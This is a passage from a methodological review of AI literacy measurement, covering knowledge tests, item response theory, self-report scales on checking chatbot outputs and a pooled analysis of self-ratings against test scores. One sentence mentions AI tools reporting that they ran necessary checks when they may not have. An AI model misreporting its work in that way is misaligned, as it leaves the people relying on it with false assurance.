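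They also objected that the right answer to all 11 awareness items is yes. The final version has none of the earlier decoys, so a person who believes that algorithms are in everything gets full marks, as on the AMCA scale. The item statistics may explain why the decoys were removed. If some respondents say yes to any technology on a list, they get the genuine items right and the decoys wrong. The decoys then fit badly with the other items, and a test builder who follows the statistics removes them.

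One result from the German validation supports this suspicion. In the remaining scenario, respondents had to pick the pictures that showed a use of algorithms, and those with higher scores were slightly more likely to wrongly pick a remote control. Dogruel's team suggests that these people were thinking of smart televisions, but they may instead tend to see algorithms everywhere. Good decoys are hard to find in any case. Film production was a doubtful one even in 2019, because algorithms produce computer-generated images.

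### Item response theory

The percentage of people who get an item right depends on who takes the test. A class of computer scientists would make every item in the table look easy. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the properties of the items and the ability of the people together, from the whole pattern of answers. In a common version, the chance that a person answers an item correctly is:

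P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **θ** (theta) is the person's ability in the subject. Researchers usually set the scale so that 0 is average and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.
- **b** is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.
- **exp** is the exponential function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the given power.

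If an item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 1/2 chance of answering correctly, because the exponent is 0 and exp(0) is 1. For a person at θ = 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 percent. At θ = −1, it is 27 percent. If the discrimination were 2, those last two chances would be 88 and 12 percent, so a response to the item would be much better evidence of which person knows the subject.

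An item best separates people whose ability is close to its difficulty. With a = 1, a person half a unit below the difficulty has a 38 percent chance of answering correctly, and a person half a unit above has a 62 percent chance. For two people who are also one unit apart, but 2.5 and 3.5 units above the difficulty, the chances are 92 and 97 percent, so the item hardly separates them. A test for a mixed population therefore needs items across the whole range of difficulty, while a test meant only to find people who need a basic course can concentrate on easy items.

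An item's discrimination, a, shows whether it belongs in the test. If a is close to 0, people who know the subject do about as well on the item as people who don't. If a is negative, they do worse, usually because the answer key is wrong or because well-informed test takers see a complication the test builder missed.

Dogruel's team used the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination. With this model, researchers can estimate a person's ability from the number of correct answers alone. They can also compare people who answered different items, as long as the items fit the model, so they can replace an outdated question without developing a whole new test.

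For multiple-choice tests, researchers often add a third number for each item, c, the chance that someone who knows nothing about it still gets it right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c would be about .25. On the item above, a person at θ = −3 would then have a 29 percent chance of success instead of 5 percent. This version allows for guessing across the group, but it can't show which of a person's correct answers were guesses.

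### The Hornberger test and ageing answer keys

The best-known test of AI knowledge for students follows Long and Magerko's list of competencies. Marie Hornberger and colleagues developed it in German in 2022, with 1,286 students. *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) reports on an updated version, which the team translated into English and gave to 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2023. This version had 29 multiple-choice items with four options each and one sorting task.

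In the sorting task, students put the steps of supervised learning in the right order. Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that people have already labelled. For a spam filter, the order would be roughly to collect emails and mark which are spam, set some aside, let the program adjust itself to the rest, and then test it on the ones set aside. Recognising the term "supervised learning" is not much help, because students have to understand why each step depends on the one before. For example, some emails have to be set aside before the program learns from the rest, because a filter tested on the same emails it learned from would look better than it is.

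Only 43 percent of students got the order right. Success on this item correlated at .45 with the score on the whole test, the second-highest correlation among the 30 items. More students (69 percent) correctly answered a more general item about learning from data, and fewer (32 percent) correctly answered one about the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning.

Students answered 15.03 of the 30 items correctly on average. Each item had four options, so blind guessing alone would give about 7.5 correct answers. If students either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the average student knew about 10 answers and guessed another 5 correctly. This estimate is rough, because students who can rule out two wrong options guess better than chance, and students with a firm misconception do worse. On the hardest item, about human influence on AI, 27 percent of students were right, barely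 above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing.

The original test was a few months old when ChatGPT came out. Hornberger and colleagues rewrote 12 items, with advice from experts, to make them less sensitive to technological change. They kept the emphasis on basic concepts, such as the principles of machine learning, rather than particular applications. They also removed two items whose difficulty depended on the student's country, leaving 28.

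A test item can become outdated in two ways. The answer scored as correct can become wrong, as with Dogruel's example of algorithms that could produce only standardised texts, or it can stay correct while the item becomes too easy. When Dogruel's team tested their scale in 2019, people needed some knowledge of the news business to know that algorithms were writing traffic reports. Anyone who has asked a chatbot for a summary can now work it out. The item is probably easier now, so a rise in scores since 2019 would partly reflect that one fact becoming obvious.

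Some test questions become outdated faster than others. The order of steps in supervised learning has been the same for decades, but the correct answers to questions about what AI can't do, or what humans do better, depend on the year. The Hornberger test includes items on the strengths of AI and of humans. Dogruel's team expected their awareness items to become outdated sooner than their knowledge items, because companies keep finding new uses for algorithms while the basic principles change slowly.

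Item statistics can give some warning that an answer key is going out of date. The best-informed people are the first to give the newly correct answer, which is still marked wrong, so the item's discrimination falls and may turn negative. Researchers will see this only if they keep collecting and reanalysing answers. A teacher who downloads a test from 2022 and only counts the correct answers will not notice the problem.

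### Short tests and low alphas

The 28-item version takes about 12 minutes. For surveys with less time, *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, by Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, presents a ten-item version that takes under five minutes. The team split the 1,465 students at random into two halves, chose the items with one half and checked the result with the other. At least one item had to come from each of Long and Magerko's five themes, and the team also looked for a spread of difficulties and high discrimination. The short version keeps the sorting task.

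Alpha fell from .74 for the long test to .61 for the ten-item short test. Ten average items from the long test would have had an alpha of about .50, so choosing which items to keep helped, but the short test's score is still too imprecise for judging individuals. Hornberger and colleagues recommend using the short test only to compare groups, and the long one to certify or select people.

They also report a correlation of .91 between the two versions. That figure overstates how well one could replace the other, because all ten items in the short test are also in the long test and the same answers counted towards both scores. Two tests with reliabilities of .61 and .74 and no shared items should correlate at no more than about .67, even if they measured exactly the same thing.

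Self-rating scales usually have higher alphas than these tests, even with far fewer items. An alpha of .74 for 28 items implies a mean correlation between items of about .09, compared with about .64 for some self-rating scales. Part of the gap arises because guessing adds noise and because right-or-wrong answers to an easy item and a hard one can't correlate strongly. But people also learn facts about AI one at a time, so a student who knows what training data are may never have heard of a legal problem with AI. The higher alpha of a self-rating scale is therefore no reason to prefer it to a test.

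### AICOS, vocabulary and looked-up answers

Students are a narrow group, and the Hornberger test had little on generative AI. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) set out to test adults in general and include newer systems. They built their AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) largely from existing questions, collecting 282 from earlier tests, including Hornberger's, and from the quizzes of online AI courses. They then removed duplicates and badly worded questions and added some of their own, which left 107.

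The researchers gave all 107 items to 514 adults in Germany, who took a median of 63 minutes to complete the whole survey. In the item response theory analysis, discrimination estimates ran from −13.15 to 4.41, so better-informed people did worse on at least one item. The researchers kept 51 items in six areas: applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, ethics, and generative AI. Every remaining item had positive discrimination, and the difficulties ran from −2.84 to 3.34. Based on the published values, an average person has a 28 percent chance of answering the hardest item correctly, mostly by guessing.

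They kept a few items with poor statistics because these covered content that no other item did. This was reasonable, since selecting items by statistics alone can remove part of the subject from a test, as apparently happened with the decoys in Dogruel's scale. One of the kept items also shows how uncertain the estimates are. In the analysis of 107 items, its guessing value was .75, meaning that three quarters of people with no relevant knowledge would get it right. In the analysis of the final 51, the value was 0 and the item was rated very easy instead. Both results are consistent with most people getting the item right, and the 514 respondents probably included too few with very low ability to show which explanation was correct.

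One AICOS item reads "What is a 'prompt'?". Its difficulty is −1.45 and its discrimination 1.00, so an average person has an 81 percent chance of answering correctly. It is statistically a good item for the lower end of the scale, but it tests vocabulary. Someone can use a chatbot well every day without knowing that the instructions they type are called prompts, or know the word and still write useless prompts. Verí also points out that vocabulary is easy to coach, so a course can raise scores by teaching the terms.

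AICOS balances such items with others in which respondents apply what they know to a short case. Markus and colleagues note that the two formats may draw on different mental processes, because a case also requires reading and applying knowledge to a new situation. Case items are closer to what most people mean by literacy, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the person may not have known the fact or may have known it and not seen that it applied.

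People who take a test at home can also look up the answers. Participants in the AICOS study promised not to use aids and agreed to let a script record when they left the page or switched tabs. The script would detect someone who opened a search engine in the same browser, but not someone who photographed the question with a phone and asked a chatbot, and chatbots answer questions about basic AI concepts well.

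The risk that people will look up answers depends on what they stand to gain. Paid survey participants have little reason to cheat, apart from wanting to look competent, and looking up 51 answers takes time. An employee who needs to pass has a strong reason to cheat. Supervised testing would prevent most cheating, but it would remove much of the convenience of an online test.

### Norms, separate scores and knowledge of how to judge claims

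A raw score such as 29 out of 51 means little to the person who gets it. In 2026, Markus and colleagues published a short form, AICOS-S, with norms that show how a large group scored. Verí reports that it has 12 items and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. The median was 8 correct answers, and scores of 4 and 11 were at about the 15th and 85th percentiles. The items come from the same six areas as the long form, but only the total score is reliable enough to use. Even the total has an alpha of .71, which implies a typical error of about half a standard deviation for one person.

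Norms show how a person compares with others, but not whether they know enough for a particular job. Norms also become outdated. If the public learns more about AI, a score of 8 will fall below the median even though the person who got it knows as much as before.

SAIL4ALL, the Scale of Artificial Intelligence Literacy for All, advises against using a single total score. It tests adults' knowledge of four broad themes, and one underlying quality did not explain all their answers. A total would hide the difference between someone who understands how AI works but not how people should use it and someone with the opposite strengths. The Hornberger and AICOS data did fit a single dimension, so researchers have not settled whether AI knowledge is one thing or several, and the answer may depend on which questions they ask.

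SAIL4ALL also comes in two formats, one with true-or-false answers and one with an agreement scale. The agreement scale lets people show uncertainty that a true-or-false answer would hide. But it shares a problem with self-ratings, because a cautious person who knows the answer may choose a milder number than a bold person who also knows it.

Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026) wrote the newest of these tests, which covers more than facts about the technology. They validated its 26 items with 800 internet users in Israel. According to Verí, the test crosses three types of knowledge (content, procedural and epistemic) with three domains (technology, the user and society). Epistemic knowledge is knowing how to judge what an AI system produces, for example understanding that a chatbot's fluent, confident style is no evidence that its answer is true. The test has only about three items for each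 of the nine combinations, too few for a precise score on any one of them.

The added epistemic items come closer than the other tests to measuring whether people check AI outputs. Someone can put the steps of supervised learning in order and still not realise that a chatbot may invent a reference. Epistemic items can show whether a person knows that references need checking, but not whether the person checks them when a deadline is near and the answer looks fine.

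Every test in this section is limited in the same way, because a high score doesn't show that someone uses AI well. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and suggest adding practical tasks. Verí gives examples of people at work who could pass a conceptual test and still give an AI tool more access than its task requires, or accept its report that it ran the necessary checks without confirming that it did. Few researchers have compared test scores with the work people do using AI, but GLAT's developers did so for their 20-item test on generative AI. AICOS scores were almost unrelated to how people rated their own AI literacy.

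## How do questionnaires measure the habit of checking AI outputs?

Someone can know that chatbots invent references and still paste one into a report without opening it. To find out who checks, researchers mostly ask people about it, using four kinds of statement:

- *Checking matters.* This is an opinion about what people ought to do.
- *I am able to check.* Here people judge their own skill. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked workers how confident they were in evaluating what AI produced for a particular task.
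- *I usually check.* People sum up their behaviour across everything they use AI for. Most statements about checking in the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, by Lau and colleagues, are of this kind.
- *I checked in the task I just did.* People describe a single occasion. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, questioned students right after they had solved a problem with AI.

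A pharmacist could truthfully say that checking AI outputs matters, that she is good at it and that she usually does it, and then admit that she accepted the last answer unchecked because a customer was waiting. A questionnaire that covered only her attitude, her skill, her usual behavior or her most recent behavior would miss the other three.

General AI literacy scales mostly measure ability. For example, the AILS item on judging an application's capabilities reveals little about what a person does with the text the application writes.

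### From 90 statements to 13

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale deals with checking more directly than the general scales do. Lau and colleagues posted it as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in May 2026.

The team adapted 90 statements from three older questionnaires on critical thinking, with 18 for each of five qualities: verification, scepticism, openness, motivation and reflection. Three senior members of the team chose the best 30. Then 24 research assistants, all students or recent graduates, read the statements in random order and matched each one to a quality. In the first of four rounds, 16 of the 30 failed because too few readers matched them as the team intended. The team reworded statements between rounds and gave the readers descriptions of the five qualities. Only three statements failed in the last round, which had five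 readers, and the team dropped them.

This exercise involved more consultation with non-experts than SNAIL or MAILS had, but it only tested whether readers could tell a statement about verification from one about, for example, scepticism. Two people can agree that a statement is about verification and still have different ideas of what counts as checking.

Next, 270 adults in the United States rated the remaining 27 statements. Scepticism and openness did not emerge as separate factors, which left verification, motivation and reflection. The team removed weak items one at a time until 17 were left, then cut four more. These were the item on whether information is still up to date and items on staying sceptical until sure of an answer, wondering whether answers are biased, and looking at things in more than one way. The finished scale therefore has no item directly about outdated or biased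 answers, though both are common reasons to check.

Five of the 13 final items are about verification. Four are about motivation, such as trying to understand why AI gives different answers, and four are about reflection, such as thinking about AI's effect on the environment. Respondents think about how they usually use AI tools and rate their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

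Researchers compute the total by averaging the items within each group and then averaging the three results, so verification makes up only a third of the score. Someone who averages 5 on verification and 2 on the other two groups gets a total of 3. Someone who averages 1 on verification and 4 on the others gets the same total, even though the first person reports checking constantly and the second reports hardly ever checking. In a sample of 376 adults, the verification factor correlated at just under .5 with each of the other two, so many people will have uneven scores across the groups. The verification average is therefore a better measure of checking than the total.

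### Is it a stable habit?

If the scale measures a habit, people who retake it a week or two later should get similar scores. Lau and colleagues tested this with two groups of young adults in Singapore, most of them students.

| | After one week (92 people) | After two weeks (122 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | .70 | .65 |
| Verification | .75 | .66 |
| Motivation | .63 | .63 |
| Reflection | .70 | .61 |

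Lau and colleagues call this stability good. Under the guideline they cite, all of these values would be moderate, because "good" starts at .75 and the verification figure after one week is .745 before rounding. The extra week may have little to do with the lower values after two weeks, because the two groups consisted of different people and the margins of error overlap.

Even with a reliability of .745, one person's verification score is typically off by about half a standard deviation. That is accurate enough to compare the averages of large groups, but a teacher could mistake random fluctuation in one student's score for progress. Single items were less reliable, with values between .36 and .71 across the two groups, so researchers who use only one statement from the scale to save space should expect a noisy measure.

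The verification items had an alpha of .89 among the American adults, well above their retest correlations in Singapore. The samples differ, but such a gap is normal. All five answers come from the same sitting, so a person who has just caught a chatbot in a mistake may rate all five higher that day. This raises alpha but lowers the retest correlation if the effect wears off before the second sitting. A stable score can also be inaccurate, since people can hold the same mistaken belief about themselves for years.

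### What the five items leave open

| Verification item | What a high rating leaves open |
|---|---|
| "I often look at the sources of AI content before I rely on it" | Whether the person opens the sources or only sees that there are some |
| "I sometimes check other sources or expert opinions to help judge what AI says" | Whether someone who always does this should agree |
| "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" | Whether the attempt gets anywhere |
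| "I think it is important to check the accuracy of the AI information" | Whether the person ever checks |
| "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear" | Whether the person checks facts or only rereads the text for clarity |

The item on importance expresses an attitude, so a person who never checks AI outputs can still agree with it completely. Even so, it grouped statistically with the other four items in the sample of 376 adults, and all five had loadings of .80 or more. People who call checking important also tend to say that they check, either because they act on their beliefs or because they describe themselves in ways that match them. A general desire to look good does not seem to explain this, since total scores were unrelated to a measure of that desire.

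The word "sometimes" causes a different problem. Someone who checks every answer could disagree with "I sometimes check other sources" because they always check, while another person with the same habit could agree strongly because "always" includes "sometimes". Someone who checks once a month would also be right to agree strongly. The item separates people who never check from everyone else reasonably well, but it is poor at separating occasional checkers from constant ones. Five of the 13 items contain "sometimes", three contain "often" and four are about what people "try" to do.

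The team introduced some of this vagueness when adapting the older questionnaires. One original statement was "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgements". In the first AI version, people "tend to check" the sources, and in what appears to be the final version, they "often look at" them. Looking at a source takes much less effort than checking its credibility. When a chatbot lists links under its answer, people can easily look at the sources without reading any of them.

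"Often" is also unclear because it can refer to how many answers someone checks or to what share of them. Suppose one person asks a chatbot 50 questions a day and checks five of the answers, while another asks two questions a week and checks both. The first person checks far more answers and may well feel that this is often, but accepts 90 percent of the chatbot's answers unchecked. Lau and colleagues found that, among 290 AI users, those who used AI more frequently had somewhat higher verification scores (r = .23), and suggest that frequent users get more practice at checking. Frequent users may also remember more occasions on which they checked.

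The instructions add to the uncertainty by giving chatbots, image generators and voice assistants as examples of AI tools. People can check whether a chatbot's legal advice is correct, but it is hard to say what checking the correctness of a generated watercolour would mean. A designer who mainly generates pictures and a solicitor who mainly asks about case law would be answering about very different things.

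Researchers could avoid several of these problems by asking for a count, such as "Of the last ten AI answers you used at work, how many did you compare with another source?" People would misremember some of the ten, but researchers could check the count against a log of their searches. They couldn't check a rating of agreement with "I often check" in the same way, because no level of agreement is correct for a given amount of checking.

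### Broader questionnaires on critical use

Two other recent questionnaires cover critical use of AI more broadly. Verí describes AILIS, which Alon and Levkovich published in 2026 after testing it with 758 adults. Its 39 items draw on information science, the study of how people find and handle information, and fall into four areas: creation and processing, assessment and critique, seeking and retrieval, and ethics. Respondents report how they handle missing evidence, factual and logical errors, identifying sources, and checking whether information is current. This gives more detail than the five verification items and covers outdated answers, which Lau and colleagues left out. AILIS also covers deciding when another source or tool would be more suitable than AI, which can make checking unnecessary. However, it is three times as long, and the score still relies on people's own accounts of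 what they do.

The Critical AI Literacy Scale (CAILS) is less about checking than readers might expect from its name. Ranieri, Biagini and Cuomo (2025), in *AI Literacy in Higher Education*, began with 118 items in four dimensions (knowledge-related, operational, critical and ethical). Five experts sorted the items, and the team dropped the 38 they placed inconsistently. The team moved another 20, about AI in education, to an appendix. They tested 40 of the remaining items with 57 doctoral students taking an AI literacy course, and then a final set of 24 with 314 first-year student teachers.

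Ranieri and colleagues define the critical dimension as communicating and collaborating well with AI and critically evaluating its impact on society. The second part resembles Dogruel's critical evaluation, and both are broader than checking. The team values checking, writing that students are fully responsible for verifying AI-generated content, but their definition of "critical" does not centre on it. They also state that the scale relies on self-reported knowledge and attitudes. Verí notes that nobody has yet compared CAILS scores with observed verification.

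A university could report either the critical dimension of CAILS or the verification factor of Lau and colleagues as "critical use of AI", but high scores on one would not guarantee high scores on the other.

### Asking about one task

Hou and colleagues asked students about a task they had just finished, rather than what they usually do. Their scale measures reliance, meaning how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI. They found four patterns of use: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. According to Verí, the team identified these patterns in 800 responses and confirmed them in another 730, then again in 1,173 responses from a second problem-solving activity.

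Students questioned in this way have less to remember and do not have to average over very different uses. The researcher also knows what the task was, so when a student reports accepting answers without thought, the researcher can judge whether the task called for care.

How a person checks AI outputs on one task may be a poor guide to how they check them on the next. In a summary for their university, Hou and colleagues note that reliance depends on context and that students may engage quite differently in technical tasks such as coding. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no such test for an essay. To describe a person's habit, researchers would therefore have to question them after several different kinds of task, which takes far longer than collecting 13 ratings.

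*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) notes that Hou's scale does not link reported behaviour to how well students did on the task, so it cannot show whether cautious students got better results. It also notes that in academic writing there is often no single recommendation to accept or reject. A student may take the structure of an essay from a chatbot, rewrite every sentence and drop half the examples. It is hard to say whether she has checked the output, and two honest students who worked this way might answer the same question differently.

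### What 319 workers said about their own tasks

Lee and colleagues also asked about particular tasks, but ones people had done in their real jobs. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had done with it, which left 936 examples after the researchers removed vague and duplicate descriptions.

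For each of the 936 examples, participants answered yes or no to whether they had done any critical thinking, and they said yes for 555 (59 percent). This figure is not a rate of checking, because it is entirely self-reported and because critical thinking here included setting a clear goal and rewriting a prompt as well as inspecting the answer. The researchers had also shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying that a piece of code was accurate. This made the question clearer but also gave participants an idea of what a thoughtful worker would say.

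The written explanations show more clearly how participants checked outputs. Of the 319 participants, 125 described testing the output against a plain standard, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 described comparing the answer with outside sources or with what they already knew. One nurse compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 participants described examining the sources that the AI itself cited. A question about looking at an AI's sources, like the first verification item, could therefore miss much of the checking people do. These counts include only what participants thought to mention, so the true numbers are probably higher.

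Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the AI's ability to do each task. With each extra point of confidence, the odds that they reported critical thinking fell by about half. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and the coefficient of −0.69 is on a logarithmic scale.) One more point would lower a 59 percent chance of saying yes to about 42 percent. The odds rose by about 30 percent with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and by about 36 percent with each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

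People's general trust in generative AI had no measurable relation to critical thinking once the model included their confidence ratings for particular tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence varies by task, so the task ratings already captured whatever general trust could explain. This is a reason to prefer questions about particular tasks. However, people with a stronger general tendency to reflect on their work reported critical thinking more often. An answer such as "I usually check" may therefore reflect a real disposition, but it averages over differences between tasks that affect what people do.

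The survey cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Each person gave both ratings at the same time, about a past event, and someone who had not checked an answer might have rated the AI highly to justify not checking. The researchers also did not measure how good the AI was at each task. If it was reliable at turning notes into a polite email, the people who trusted it without checking were behaving sensibly.

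### Is a higher score better?

On all of these scales, people who report more checking get a higher checking score. But checking takes time, and whether it is worth the time depends on the answer in question. Four quantities matter:

- **p** is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- **d** is the chance that a check would catch the error.
- **L** is the loss if the error gets through.
- **c** is the cost of the check.

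Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With a check, a person always pays c and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + p·(1 − d)·L. The check is the cheaper choice when

p·d·L > c

Suppose a missed error would add an hour of work, a check takes five minutes, and the check always catches the error (d = 1). The break-even error rate is then 5/60, or 8.3 percent. If fewer than about one answer in twelve is wrong, checking them all takes more time than it saves on average. If the check catches only half the errors, the break-even rate doubles to 16.7 percent.

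If a chatbot gave wrong or outdated answers to 14 percent of questions about how to vote, and each wrong answer sent someone to the wrong polling place and wasted an hour, a five-minute check that caught every error would prevent an average loss of 8.4 minutes. A check that caught only 60 percent of the errors would still save slightly more time than it took. A mistake about a registration deadline could prevent someone from voting, which is a much greater loss than five minutes.

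The rate also depended on the chatbot, at about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If these figures are taken at face value, the same check would be more than three times as likely to find a problem for a Claude user as for a ChatGPT user.

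The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey gave reasons for not thinking critically that fit the rule quite well. Fifty-five said their tasks were too trivial, so L was small. Eighty-three mentioned trusting the AI, which amounts to believing that p is low. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they did not know the subject well enough, so d was low. Forty-four lacked time, so c was high. One of them, a sales representative, had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired. By contrast, a pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional review because an error might have led to her suspension.

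These reasons can still be mistaken. Some participants believed that AI tools always gave truthful information, which sets p at zero. Someone who never checks is unlikely to learn otherwise unless an error causes visible trouble. Lee and colleagues add that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may lose the skill from lack of practice. Both points justify checking somewhat more than the rule recommends for any single answer, particularly with a new tool or an unfamiliar subject.

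A made-up week of 20 AI answers shows how this affects the scores. Ten answers are risky, each with a 14 percent chance of an error that wastes an hour. The other ten are nearly harmless, each with a 2 percent chance of an error that wastes ten minutes. Checking an answer takes five minutes and catches any error.

| Answers checked | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
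| The ten risky ones | 50 | 84 | +34 |
| The ten harmless ones | 50 | 2 | −48 |
| All 20 | 100 | 86 | −14 |

The person who checks all 20 answers can truthfully give the highest rating to "I often check AI content", yet loses 14 minutes more over the week than someone who checks nothing. The two people who check ten answers each could truthfully choose the same rating, although their results differ by 82 minutes. If each risky error wasted two hours, checking everything would save 70 minutes, but checking only the risky answers would save 118.

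Questionnaire items that leave out stakes and error rates can give high scores to people who check a lot, or who say they do. These scores are useful when a group's tasks are all alike and risky enough to justify a check. For pharmacists who ask a chatbot about doses, for example, a higher score means safer work if the answers are truthful. But when people use AI for tasks as different as tax questions and birthday messages, the same items don't measure whether someone knows which answers to check, and they give a lower score to someone who sensibly doesn't check the birthday messages. To measure that judgement, researchers would have to ask separately about checking tax answers and birthday messages, and score the difference.

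## Do self-ratings agree with test scores?

Few studies of AI literacy have checked how well self-ratings reflect knowledge by giving the same people a questionnaire and a test, then correlating the scores. In these studies, people who rated themselves highly did slightly better on the test, or no better.

### Opposite predictions from one research group

In November 2023, 120 working adults in Germany rated their own AI literacy on the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) and took the 30-question Hornberger test. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024), in *Meta AI literacy scale*, had predicted that the two scores would be "highly correlated". The correlation was .21, so the two measures shared about 4 percent of their variation. With only 120 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .03 to .38. The researchers still counted their prediction as confirmed because the correlation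 was positive and unlikely to be due to chance.

They had expected the test to correlate mainly with total AI literacy and with two parts of MAILS, self-rated knowledge and the self-rated ability to create AI. Self-rated knowledge correlated with the test at .25, slightly higher than the total did. The self-rated ability to create AI barely correlated with the test (.02), although its items include being able to program new AI applications.

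People who said they could control feelings such as frustration while using AI did better on the test (r = .41). This was the strongest of the 12 correlations, and nobody had predicted it. Koch and colleagues suggest that managing one's emotions helps with learning about any subject. That is possible, but the largest of many correlations in a small sample is usually an overestimate, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

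Markus and colleagues compared 514 adults' scores on the AICOS test with their answers to the ten-item version of MAILS. The correlation was .04, with a plausible range of about −.05 to .13. This time the researchers had predicted a low correlation, citing earlier research in which people's beliefs about their knowledge were only weakly related to their actual knowledge. They set .20 as the highest correlation they would accept, and presented the result as discriminant evidence for AICOS.

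Astrid Carolus and Carolin Wienrich worked on both studies. A correlation near zero counted in favour of AICOS in the 2025 study, although the same result would have counted against MAILS in the 2024 one. Predicting a near-zero correlation is reasonable if MAILS measures how competent people feel, but anyone who accepts that prediction can't also use the .21 correlation to argue that MAILS shows what people know.

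### Pooling three studies

In September 2026, Verí combined these two correlations with one from the short test AICOS-S, whose developers reported a correlation of .05 with the short MAILS in a study of 2,131 German-speaking adults. The method, meta-analysis, gives more weight to studies with more participants. Verí first converted each correlation r to a value z = atanh(r). This makes the sampling error depend on the number of participants, N, and hardly at all on the correlation itself. The variance of z is 1/(N − 3), and Verí's main model found no measurable differences between the studies beyond sampling error, so each study's weight was simply N − 3:

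pooled z = (117 × .213 + 511 × .040 + 2,128 × .050) / 2,756 = .055

Converting back to a correlation also gives .055. This pooled figure is close to the AICOS-S correlation of .05 because AICOS-S has 77 percent of the weight.

The 95 percent interval for the correlation, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −.047 to .156. It is wide for 2,765 people because three studies give little information about how much results vary between studies. Verí allowed for this by multiplying the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. A conventional interval would run from .018 to .092 and exclude zero. For anyone hoping to replace a test with self-ratings, the upper end matters more than whether the interval includes zero, because even a correlation of .156 would mean that the two scores shared only about 2.4 percent of their variation.

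The largest study also has an unexplained discrepancy. It reports a correlation of .05 with a p-value of .11, but with 2,131 people the p-value should be about .02. (The p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation is zero.) A sample of about 1,000 would give the reported p-value, so perhaps only some of the participants completed both measures. Verí used the full number rather than guess. If the true number were about 1,000, the pooled correlation would still be only about .06.

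Without AICOS-S, the pooled correlation is .107, but the interval runs from −.747 to .828, which includes strong correlations in either direction. A more serious limitation is that all three studies came from the same research programme and used some version of MAILS, so they can't show whether answers to the AILS or SNAIL would agree better with a test. Verí had found other candidate studies, including one of a professional group, but had not finished extracting their results. GLAT's developers gave 83 people both a test and a self-rating, but their published analysis does not include the simple correlation between the two.

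### Twelve correlations from Taiwanese teachers

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, provide evidence from outside that programme. In February 2025 they surveyed practising and trainee schoolteachers in Taiwan, 288 of whom completed both the self-ratings and the test. The researchers designed both around the same framework so that they would cover similar ground.

Teachers rated statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" from 1 to 5. The test put the teachers in practical situations. For one question, they had to choose which of four tasks related to a video game called for a high temperature, a chatbot setting that controls how varied the answers are. The right answer was brainstorming new costume designs for a character, because the other three tasks called for accuracy more than variety.

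After dropping weak items, the researchers had four self-rating scores and three test scores, which gave 12 correlations.

| Self-rating | Test: conceptual understanding | Test: evaluating AI's capabilities | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | .24 | .14 | .14 |
| Use | .18 | .10 | .10 |
| Evaluation | .17 | .10 | .07 |
| Ethics | .23 | .17 | .11 |

All 12 correlations are positive, and seven are large enough that each is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they write in their discussion that the two kinds of measure "are not correlated", but they are right to conclude that researchers can't use them interchangeably.

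Verí averaged the 12 correlations to get .146 and combined this figure with the results of the other three studies, which raised the pooled correlation to .079 (interval −.025 to .181). This calculation is rougher because the average includes pairs with little reason to match closely, such as self-rated ethics and a test of AI's capabilities.

### Six profiles of teachers

Zhang and colleagues also used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. Six groups fitted the data best.

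| Teachers | Self-ratings | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (15%) | High | Lower |
| 59 (20%) | Low | Near average |
| 47 (16%) | Average | Fairly high |
| 40 (14%) | Moderately high | Moderately high |
| 62 (22%) | Near average | Near average |
| 37 (13%) | Near average | Near average |

The researchers describe the 43 teachers as overestimating their competence and the 59 as underestimating it. They call the 47 with fairly high test scores "balanced", though these teachers also rated themselves lower than their results suggested. On these figures, at least as many teachers underrated themselves as overrated themselves.

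These labels describe only how a teacher compares with the other teachers. The researchers had converted every score to a distance from the sample's average, so if all 288 teachers had overrated themselves by the same amount, the analysis would not have shown it. A weak correlation would also produce groups with mismatched scores. Even if the teachers had filled in the questionnaire at random, some would have scored high on one measure and low on the other. The profiles are a useful description of the mismatch, but they are not separate evidence that distinct types of self-assessor exist.

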